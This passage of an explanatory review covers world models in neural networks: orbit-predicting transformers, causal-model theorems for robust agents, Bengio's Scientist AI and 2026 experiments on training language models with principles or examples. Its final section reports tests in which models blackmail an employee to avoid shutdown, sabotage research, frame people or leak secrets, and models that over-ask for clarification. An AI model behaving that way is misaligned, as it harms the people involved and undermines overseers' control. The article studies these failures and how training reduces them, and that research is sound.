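1 − R² ≈ 0.52D^(−1.15)V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. By this formula, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data to get an equally good map.

They therefore gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and it then predicted orbits better than networks that used bins.

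What this network represented depended on how many past positions it received, as linear readouts showed:

| Past positions | R² for force | R² for the shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, the network can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did. With two there is hardly any curve to continue, but under Newton's law two are enough. For a short time step Δt,

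r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)Δt²/|r(t)|³

where r is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull.

Suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the values Liu and colleagues used. It is now at (1, 0), and one step earlier it was at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity, its next position would be (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull moves it 0.04 inwards, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. To predict this position from the previous two, the network has to produce the 0.04, so it is not surprising that the force can be read from its internal numbers.

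### What the short context depends on

If the sun in this example were twice as heavy, the same two positions would lead to about (0.940, 0.199) instead. So two positions are enough only for someone who already knows how strongly the sun pulls. Every sun had the same mass in the simulations by Liu and colleagues, but in those by Vafa and colleagues the masses ranged from 0.5 to 5 times that of our sun, so a network would have needed at least a third position to work out the pull.

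The last two positions of Uranus would not have revealed Neptune, which was then undiscovered. Le Verrier needed decades of observations because Neptune's effect on the orbit of Uranus built up slowly. Limiting a network to the recent past helps when the recent past contains everything relevant to the prediction, but otherwise it removes necessary evidence.

Liu and his co-authors also knew which law they were looking for. They chose two positions because Newton's law requires two, and they looked for force because they already knew its formula. They acknowledge that linear readouts only work if researchers already know what to look for. Someone studying a system with an unknown law would not know how many past positions to include.

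The force readout is also weaker evidence than it seems, despite its R² of 0.999. Rearranging the formula shows that the sun's pull is proportional to r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt), a weighted sum of three positions. If a network represented all three precisely, a linear readout could recover the force no matter how the network had found the next position.

The networks with longer contexts made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. Kepler's method worked better on this task. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu argues that Kepler's method is a legitimate way to model the world. People can predict where a thrown ball will land without solving Newton's equations. He suggests that a network would be more likely to learn Newton's law if it also had to predict chaotic motion, where continuing a simple curve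 fails.

This agrees with the findings of Vafa and colleagues more than the two papers' titles suggest. Training the network only to continue ellipses did little to make it represent anything else, and what it learned did not help it predict forces.

### Whether fine-tuning damages the evidence

Fine-tuning changes a network, so it could destroy the knowledge that researchers are trying to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a linear readout for the force. The readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after fine-tuning the whole network. A readout fitted to the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's processing of those positions contributed to the result.

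They think the fine-tuning data were too narrow. Every example had a sun of the same mass, and the network's representation of speed and distance weakened during fine-tuning. The forces the fine-tuned network predicted for Jupiter pointed roughly the wrong way. Narrow data could explain the poor results for our own solar system, but not so easily the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with different suns.

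Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova badly. The best linear readout of the explosion's energy was off by 140 per cent, but fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent, presumably because the network learned to estimate the energy from the new examples.

The evidence for Newton's law itself is limited. The best formula from symbolic regression on the linear readout's predictions was 0.1/r² plus a complicated sine term. The simplest was 1/(1/r + 1.16), which implies that gravity gets stronger with distance. The readout also did badly for Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4.

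Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result from a similar readout in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They fitted linear readouts for acceleration to four versions of an orbit network, again without changing the network. The errors were 99 per cent as large as those from always predicting zero. These networks had trained on 100,000 orbits instead of 10 million, which may be why they represented so little about acceleration. Even so, a network can predict orbits fairly well without representing forces in a form that a linear readout can recover.

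A linear readout tests whether information is present in a network, while fine-tuning on a few examples tests whether the network uses that information for a new task. The second test is usually more important to a scientist who wants to adapt a trained network to a new problem, but failing it does not prove that the information was absent before fine-tuning.

### Orbits outside the training range

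Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested whether their networks could predict orbits outside the range of their training data. Vafa and colleagues chose the range so that our solar system would fall inside it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would work under radically new conditions, but they tested theirs on the same kinds of orbit it was trained on.

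Predicting forces accurately within the training range would not guarantee this. Planets in the simulations by Liu and colleagues stayed between 0.1 and 3.6 units from the sun. A network could fit the force almost perfectly over those distances with some curve other than 1/r² and still be badly wrong at a distance of 10, as the quadratic was for the skydiver.

Christou and colleagues did run such tests, on networks with some physics added. One version also learned to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This reduced its average squared error in position from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units (an astronomical unit is the distance from the earth to the sun). Training a network to predict forces raised the average error to 4.88, although the results varied greatly between training runs. Another version, which calculated its predictions partly from the distances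 and relative motion between bodies, had the lowest error of those trained more than once, 0.06.

These figures are all for orbits similar to those in the training data. For stars heavier than any in the training data, the version that used distances had an average squared error of about 12,000, compared with 100 for a new set of systems with ordinary stars. Even 100 is far above 0.06, so something other than the star's mass was also increasing the error.

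The networks had trained only on systems with one planet. When the researchers tested four versions on systems with four planets, which also had different masses, all four did worse on average than a forecast that the planets would not move, which had a squared error of 97. The version that used distances, the best of the four on familiar orbits, had an error of about 50,000. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so a person using either Newton's law or Kepler's ellipses would only have had to do the one-planet calculation four times. Christou and colleagues could keep the predictions for existing planets stable by running the network on each planet separately, but then the researchers supplied the knowledge that the planets move independently.

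## What an agent must know to act well after conditions change

Unlike the networks trained on orbits, which only had to make predictions, an agent chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, so relying on a pattern that no longer holds can lead it to choose badly. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that an agent can keep choosing well after many different changes only if it has learned, in some form, what causes what.

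### A stuck barometer

Suppose that storms come on 30 per cent of days and that a ship's barometer is right 90 per cent of the time, both in storms and in calm. In 100 days there will be about 27 stormy days with a low reading and 7 calm days with one. A low reading therefore means a 27 in 34, or 79 per cent, chance of a storm. After a high reading, the chance is 5 per cent.

A day in port costs the captain 1 unit in lost earnings, and sailing into a storm costs 2 in damage, so sailing is better when the chance of a storm is below 50 per cent. The captain therefore stays in port when the reading is low and sails when it is high.

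One day the barometer's needle sticks at low. The chance of a storm is now 30 per cent every day, even though the reading is always low. A captain who follows the old pattern stays in port and loses 1 unit a day. A captain who knows that the weather moves the needle, and that the needle is stuck, ignores it and sails, and loses an average of 0.6 units a day. Following the old pattern now has a regret of 0.4 units a day.

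Nobody could have worked this out from the ship's log alone. The log fits equally well with an absurd theory in which the needle controls the weather, with the needle low on 34 per cent of days and a low needle causing a storm 79 per cent of the time. Both theories predict the same frequency for each combination of needle reading and weather, and their predictions differ only when something changes.

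| Change | Chance of a storm at a low reading, if the weather moves the needle | The same, if the needle moves the weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 79% |
| Needle stuck at low | 30% | 79% |
| Needle fitted backwards | 5% | 79% |
| Summer, when five storms in six fail to form | 32% | 13% |

A causal model lists the direct causes of each variable and how likely each value is given those causes. The captain's correct model is

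P(weather, needle) = P(weather) × P(needle | weather)

Researchers call an outside change to a variable an intervention, and write do(needle = low) for forcing the needle to low. This replaces the second factor and leaves the first unchanged, so the chance of a storm stays at 30 per cent. In the absurd theory, the factors are P(needle) and P(weather | needle), and the chance of a storm after the same intervention is 79 per cent.

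### The Richens–Everitt theorems

A captain might conceivably cope with all these changes by some means other than a causal model, such as a well-chosen inductive bias. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that this is not possible if the set of changes is large enough. They considered every change that fixes, shifts or otherwise alters a variable without regard to the others, and every random mixture of such changes. The agent learns which change has occurred and chooses a policy, meaning a rule for what to do given what it observes. They proved three things:

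- If the agent's policy is the best possible after every such change, its policies determine the true causal model of everything that influences how well it does.
- If its regret never exceeds a small amount δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.
- Conversely, an agent with the true causal model can find the best policy after any such change. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error.

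The theorems hold for "almost all" decision problems. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as a variable that affects only the spread of a second variable when the agent cares only about the second variable's average. The theorems also assume that the best decision depends on the conditions. A captain who is always better off staying in port, for example, can decide well without knowing anything about the weather.

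The proof shows how to reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an outsider knows the captain's costs but nothing about weather or barometers. The outsider describes various changes to a captain who always chooses well, and watches what the captain does:

1. The outsider says that the needle is stuck at low, and that the weather is ordinary with probability q and certain to be stormy otherwise. The captain sails when q is near 1 and stays in port when it is near 0. The switch comes when the chance of a storm, 0.3q + (1 − q), is exactly 50 per cent, at q = 0.714. The outsider, who does not know the 0.3, can calculate it from the switching point as 1 − 0.5/0.714.
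2. The outsider repeats this with the needle stuck at high. The switch comes at the same point, so moving the needle does not affect the weather.
3. The outsider says that the barometer is working but the share of stormy days has changed. At a low reading the captain starts staying in port once storms come on more than 10 per cent of days, and at a high reading once they come on more than 90 per cent. Only a barometer that is right 90 per cent of the time in both kinds of weather would produce both figures.

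The outsider now has the captain's whole causal model. Richens and Everitt prove that a similar method works for larger networks of causes, including causes the agent never observes directly. They also tested it on 1,000 random simulated environments to measure how the agent's regret affects the accuracy of the recovered model.

People often quote a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that the result technically shows much less, and that a controller with a trivial rule could satisfy it.

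The method and the proof don't depend on how the agent was built or trained. A neural network that learned entirely from examples would have to meet the same condition as a program with the causes written in by hand. "Learned a causal model" means that someone could work out the model from the agent's policies, not that the agent reasons about causes. A giant table listing the right action for every possible change would meet this definition, although no real agent could store one.

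The theorems also limit what training can achieve, because an agent cannot learn a causal model that its data leave undetermined. A network trained only on the ship's log could not reliably handle a stuck needle without a further assumption. Barometer readings from a summer would help, even without weather records. Low readings should fall from 34 to 14 per cent of days if the weather moves the needle, but stay at 34 if the needle moves the weather. The climate emulators were in a similar position until researchers varied carbon dioxide at random, which removed its confounding with sea temperature.

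### Where the theorems stop applying

The theorems assume that the agent knows what has changed. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes their main result stronger, because coping with an unknown change is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge. But the assumption weakens the converse, that a causal model is enough to act well. A captain with a perfect causal model who does not notice that the needle is stuck will still stay in port. The model does help the captain notice, because if the weather is independent from day to day, a working barometer would read low five days in a row only about once in 220 five-day periods.

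The proof also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its environment. Sailing does not change the weather, but a central bank changes the economy when it raises interest rates, and a robot moves the objects around it. Richens and Everitt expected that they could extend the proof to such cases. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, shows the result holds "even under mediation", meaning even when decisions affect the outcome through the environment.

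A causal model prepares an agent only for interventions on variables the model already includes. If pirates arrive in waters that never had any, a complete causal model of storms and barometers does not help. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the earth's age failed in much the same way, because his model did not include radioactivity.

Finally, the agent must do well after *every* change in a very large set, including some that nobody would test. An agent that has passed a dozen tests may have learned only the causal links those tests involved.

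### Many goals instead of many environments

A captain might also have to pursue new goals in familiar waters. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related theorem for this case in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. A world model here is an estimate of all these probabilities.

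The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. Suppose that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Its choices then determine an estimate of each probability with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose a captain must choose between two goals, getting through a strait on more than k of 100 attempts or getting through on k or fewer. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, a good captain will switch from the first goal to the second as k rises past about 30. The switching point therefore reveals the probability, and longer sequences of attempts reveal it more precisely.

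With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. The same limit applies to an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one on goals of 901 steps. Even a poor agent must therefore know a lot about its environment to achieve very long goals. For rare events, the limit is much looser relative to their probability. If P is 0.001, with n and δ as in the first example, the error can be as large as 0.0047, so the agent might treat the event as impossible or as nearly six times as likely as it is.

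An agent that pursues only goals for the next step doesn't need such a model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem covers only environments that the agent can observe fully, and it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

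Coping with new environments requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. To pursue any goal in ordinary conditions, the captain needs to know how likely each combination of weather and needle position is tomorrow. He doesn't need to know which one affects the other, which matters only when something interferes with one of them. An agent could therefore handle many tasks in familiar conditions and still fail when a needle sticks.

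### Planning for the worst nearby odds

Someone without a causal model can still prepare for change by assuming that the true odds differ somewhat from those in the data. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the decision x that makes

the largest value of E_Q[loss(x, z)], over all Q near P̂,

as small as possible. P̂ is the distribution of outcomes in the data, Q is any distribution within a chosen distance of it, z is the outcome, and E_Q is the average when outcomes follow Q. The method is less cautious than minimax regret, which ignores the odds completely.

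What counts as near depends on how the planner measures distance. Suppose that the highest sea surge at a harbour was 2 metres in 80 of the past 100 years and 3 metres in the other 20. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the data:

D(Q‖P̂) = Σ Q(z) ln(Q(z)/P̂(z))

Raising the chance of a 3-metre surge from 20 to 30 per cent gives a divergence of 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8), or 0.028. But a 5-metre surge has P̂ = 0, so giving it any chance means dividing by zero, and the divergence is infinite. No finite neighbourhood, however large, contains a distribution in which the sea rises above 3 metres, so the planner would see no reason to build a higher wall. Swapping Q and P̂ in the formula allows unseen outcomes, but a 500-metre surge then counts as no further from the data than a 5-metre one.

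The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total of probability times distance moved needed to turn one into the other. Moving 2 per cent of the probability from 3 metres to 5 gives 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 metres, so a neighbourhood of that size includes distributions with a 2 per cent chance of a surge higher than any on record. It also includes distributions with a 0.4 per cent chance of a 13-metre surge. The distance does not depend on whether the sea could rise that far, so the planner needs some knowledge of tides and storms to set a sensible limit.

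Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on the decision. Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki (2022), in *Beyond IID*, compared robust methods with choosing what would have worked best on past data. For deciding how much stock to order, the simpler method did about as well as any method could, because a small change in demand causes only a small loss. For setting a price, it could fail badly. If every past customer would have paid up to 100, the best price on past data is 100. If the next customer will pay only 99.99, the seller loses the whole sale. A slightly lower price protects against such small changes. At 95, the seller would have made the sale and given up only about 5.

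But robust optimisation would not have helped the captain. When the needle sticks, 66 per cent of the probability moves, mostly from calm days with a high reading to calm days with a low one. A neighbourhood of distributions large enough to include this change would also include one with storms on 96 per cent of days, so a captain planning for the worst case would never leave port. The causal model lets the captain respond to this change without guarding against every other change of the same size.

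### Designing AI systems to extrapolate

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that designers must build AI systems for extrapolation from the start. People test a system in a limited range of conditions, then use it in far more varied ones, some of which the system itself may create. Its good behaviour will probably carry over badly to those conditions unless the designers have worked out how it should carry over.

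Armstrong gives the example of an AI chief executive whose goal is to make money. If its idea of money is just a number in an account, it may change the number. If it correctly pursues real money, it may sacrifice everything else that people value. These failures are easy to foresee because the goal is explicit. Armstrong thinks the apparent safety of a system that only aims for a good-enough result, or has learned something like respect for people, is mostly an illusion, because nobody knows what such loosely defined aims would lead to in new conditions and so nobody can picture the disaster. He prefers a system with an explicit goal, firmly tied to real things in the world, and a good method of extending human values to new situations. Other designs might work, but he wants equally rigorous proof that they do.

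This sets a requirement without showing how to meet it, and critics doubt that desirable behaviour can be made to carry over to new conditions at all. Another approach is to restrict the conditions a system can meet. A route planner may meet new maps but never a new kind of problem, and Armstrong makes an exception for very narrow systems like this. Some loosely defined designs may also be safe, since not knowing how a system would fail is a reason to distrust it but hardly evidence that it would fail.

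A causal model would not solve Armstrong's problem either. Richens and Everitt show that an agent can use the same model to pursue any goal that depends on the model's variables. An agent could therefore perfectly predict the effects of its actions in new conditions and still pursue the wrong goal.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, proposes to avoid giving the core system any goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without acting in it. One part would generate causal theories and weigh them by how well they fit the data and how short they are. The other would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions. In symbols, for a theory T,

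P(T | data) ∝ P(data | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | T) × P(T | data)

The sum runs over all the theories. If the captain uses this method and the two theories about the needle are equally long, each starts with a weight of one half. With the needle stuck at low, the average chance of a storm is half of 30 per cent plus half of 79 per cent, or 55 per cent, so the captain should stay in port. Suppose the captain then finds an old summer record of 20 days, with 3 low readings. The correct theory makes this record about six times as probable as the other does, so its weight rises to 86 per cent. The average falls to 37 per cent, so the captain should sail.

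Ordinary training might have settled on either theory, since both fit the log. Averaging is safer when one of two plausible theories predicts serious harm, because that prediction still affects the result. But averaging includes only the theories under consideration. If the true theory is missing, or so long that it gets almost no weight, averaging can give a wrong answer high probability.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also expect the theories to help with conditions that are rare in the data. They compare this with Go, whose rules fit on a page. A program that knows the rules can play itself millions of times and learn from positions that no human game has reached. A Scientist AI would likewise generate artificial examples from its theories and train on them. Unlike the rules of Go, which are known exactly, a theory of the world may be wrong, and training on its consequences would spread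 the mistake. The researchers acknowledge that this approach has generally worked less well when the system has to learn the rules, and that the methods for weighing theories have so far handled only short theories in narrow subjects.

An essay on the proposal, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, objects that a system that only observes cannot find out what causes what without causal assumptions, just as someone reading the ship's log cannot. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, because causes usually come before their effects and people are usually right when they say that one thing causes another. The author answered that such a system would merely be indexing what people already know. The objection seems too strong where people have already done experiments, because the results are records of interventions, and a system can learn from those without acting.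 It has more force where nobody has done the experiments, since a Scientist AI could suggest them but somebody else would have to carry them out.

In the essay, Bengio also warns that a system's answers can be dangerous even if it has no goals. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent. He proposes a guardrail in which the system estimates the chance that an answer or action will cause harm and blocks it if the chance is too high.

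Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The training data would distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training would never reward the system for the effects of its answers. They then prove that

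P(dangerous system) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous systems among those with about the same training error, before training makes some of them more likely than others, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. The argument is that R is tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training does not reward such errors. The inequality is proved under stated conditions, but nobody has measured C or R for a real system.

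Even if both are small, the proof does not cover mistakes caused by missing data. It compares the system with the best conclusions anyone could draw from the same data and starting assumptions, not with the truth. If those data contain no sign of a new hazard, a system that meets the standard perfectly could still miss it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues treat this as a separate question that their theorems do not settle.

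Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that his group planned to start with a rough version. He said the mathematics would probably not apply to this version because it would not meet all the conditions. He expected it to be useful as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents, and hoped to build an agent on the same principles later.

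## Training language models on principles or on examples of good behaviour

Bengio's Scientist AI is still a proposal, but companies already sell language models that act as agents and have to train them to behave well. They can show a model examples of good behaviour, teach it the principles behind them, or do both. In 2026 Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI and several other groups measured how well each kind of training carries over to situations outside the training data.

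### Why safety training leaves gaps

No company can train a model on every situation it might face. Suppose situations differed in only 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the model can send email, whether its instructions conflict, and whether anyone is checking its work. There would be just over a million (2²⁰) different situations, and 10,000 training examples would cover less than 1 per cent of them.

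Some new situations are further from the training data than others. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural-network researcher, gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. If its training data include forks with three and five tines, a fork with four is new but falls between the examples. A fork with six tines lies just outside them, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table lies much further out. The essay suggests that most safety tests are only slightly outside the training data, whereas training a chatbot and hoping that it would also run the world well is more like expecting the network to recognise the wooden fork.

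Anthropic found a gap in the safety training of Claude 4, the family of models it released in 2025. The training consisted almost entirely of conversations, but people also used the models as agents that act through software tools. In one test, a model handling a company's email reads messages showing that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from across the industry sometimes responded by blackmailing the employee.

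*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for Claude's misbehaviour. The safety training might have rewarded it by accident, the training for other skills might have done so, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so that the models fell back on what they had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. The researchers think the last explanation is largely right. Further reinforcement learning made the misbehaviour less common, which is hard to explain if that training was the cause. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so it had apparently learned how Claude should behave in a conversation more than how an AI should behave in general.

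### Examples that give reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried training a model on examples of good behaviour in situations like those in the test. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival system. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. In three tests that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

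Next, the researchers generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training. The AI had already resisted every temptation in the first set of transcripts, so its actions in the new set were no better. But it reasoned more about its ethics and values, and training on the new transcripts cut the rate to about 3 per cent.

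| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptations similar to the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice in the last row is much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether to let automated defences disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, suggests ways to speed up human approval, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. Three million tokens of such advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens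 of test-like data. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment.

Anthropic saw a similar pattern in the models it released. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models differ in other ways.

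It is less clear that the reasons themselves caused the improvement. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's principles. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. Training on discussions of dilemmas therefore helped little unless the answers were of high quality, and the rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it.

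The first set of transcripts also contained some reasons. In one transcript, an AI declines to sabotage a competitor because doing so would compromise its integrity. The experiment therefore compared brief reasons with fuller ones and did not test examples without reasons.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tried a small version of the same idea on open models, whose weights anyone can download. One experiment trained a model to put its final answer to maths problems in a box, then checked whether it did so for other questions. The paper reports that behaviour transferred better when the training included the reason for it. Better ethical advice cannot explain this result, because a formatting rule has no moral content.

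More varied examples can also help without any explanation of principles. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools and more complicated background instructions to conversations in which users made harmful requests. The requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but the model improved somewhat faster on the agent tests. Adding tools weakened a link in the original data, where good behaviour nearly always appeared in plain conversations, just as high carbon dioxide always occurred with a warm sea in the climate emulator's training data.

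### Teaching principles through documents

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the model should think, behave and choose between conflicting goals. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about this constitution, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not deal with blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations, but the models' blackmail rate still fell from 65 to 19 per cent. These figures are for blackmail alone, in models with little other safety training, so we cannot compare them directly with those in the table.

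The researchers also turned the documents into conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers. The conversations taught the constitution less well than the documents did, possibly because models learn most of their facts from documents and learn how to use those facts from conversations.

A model might memorise a constitution without following it. In these experiments, models that remembered the constitution better also committed less blackmail, so the training had some effect on behaviour. But models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think", and this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

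Li, Wichers and colleagues showed more directly how documents change what a model learns from examples in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on the same conversations expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things, or just the taste. Before the fine-tuning, the researchers trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and the other on documents that explained them by American culture.

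The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese examples fitted both explanations equally well, just as the ship's log fitted both theories of the barometer. The documents provided the inductive bias that determined which explanation each copy learned. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on both the documents and the cheese examples.

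Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem, in which an AI agent that handles a company's email discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to leak secrets or put an employee in danger. The documents explained, among other things, how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The examples were short conversations without tools. The table gives the rate of harmful behaviour for two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

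| Model | Before training | Examples with written reasoning only | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The tests were out-of-distribution in form, because the model had to use tools and discover the temptation itself, but their subject was closer to the training documents, which were specifically about self-preservation and guarding one's goals. The result shows that a model can apply an explained principle in an unfamiliar format. It is weaker evidence that a model can apply a principle to problems its writers did not have in mind.

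More examples could also make up for the lack of documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. When also trained on the documents, Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many examples with written reasoning to do equally well. With the largest numbers of examples, the model rarely misbehaved with or without the documents, so the difference almost disappeared. A harder test might have shown a larger difference. On this evidence, the main advantage of teaching principles is that a developer needs fewer examples, which matters most where examples are hard to get.

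### Explanations or more rules

A developer worried about gaps could add more rules instead of explaining the existing ones. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using three documents with the same five core rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the second's length. They used the same amount of training data for each.

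Both additions reduced harmful behaviour in the email tests. They differed more in how often the models misused their own safety rules to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the subrules and 2 per cent with the reasons. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 6, 2 and 0 per cent. The reasons probably helped more because a rule is harder to misread when its purpose is stated. The subrules helped too, so a longer list of specific cases can be of some use in new conditions.

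*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) addresses a related problem: a company may want to change its principles after training. The method trains a model to reason about whatever principles it receives along with a request. The trained models committed fewer serious violations of principles that were not in the training data, including in finance and medicine, which the training had not covered. They also followed new principles better than models that simply received them as standing instructions. Because the models learn a general skill of applying principles, a bad principle could be a problem, but supplying explicitly harmful ones did not seem to damage their existing safety training.

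### When documents did not help

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports much less encouraging results. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that choose badly, and gave a third no such documents. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems.

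On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly led to similar scores, and both copies did at least as well as the one trained without documents. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the copy trained on documents about good ones. When the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score.

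These documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so giving reasons in a document is not enough by itself. The documents differed from Anthropic's, which described a particular constitution and Claude's character in detail. OpenAI also deliberately left out later safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Li and colleagues had found that documents alone had much less effect than documents followed by examples of good behaviour.

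The later training may matter most. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but they used reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. We can't tell from this result whether the benefit would survive a long run of mathematics and coding problems with no safety training, like the one in OpenAI's experiment.

A Google DeepMind team got mixed results when it tried these methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Training on examples of good conversations improved results on all four safety tests, although each test differed from the training, such as by lasting many turns or involving tools. Training on documents improved most results but not all. The team went many weeks without any success from documents, and its early models could list the desired traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

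The team also found that a model can learn the wrong rule from good examples. To encourage a model to check what users want, the team generated examples in which it asked users to clarify vague requests. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even for "What is 1+1?" The examples fitted the rule "always ask" as well as they fitted "ask when the request is vague". Google DeepMind reduced such problems by searching the data for patterns that appeared too often. It also suspects that the documents worked better when they explained how to balance the traits and when not to apply them.

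### Grading good behaviour case by case

OpenAI has had more success with a method that doesn't give the model a constitution to read. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A language model wrote the practice cases in 12 fields, from medicine to creative writing, using descriptions of 15 traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction.

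Each case has its own grading criteria. In one, a manager wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit in 50 minutes. Changing the lights means updating the robots' software while most of them are working. A good answer should recommend the least risky plan that would work, limit any update to a few robots on their chargers, and say plainly what could still go wrong.

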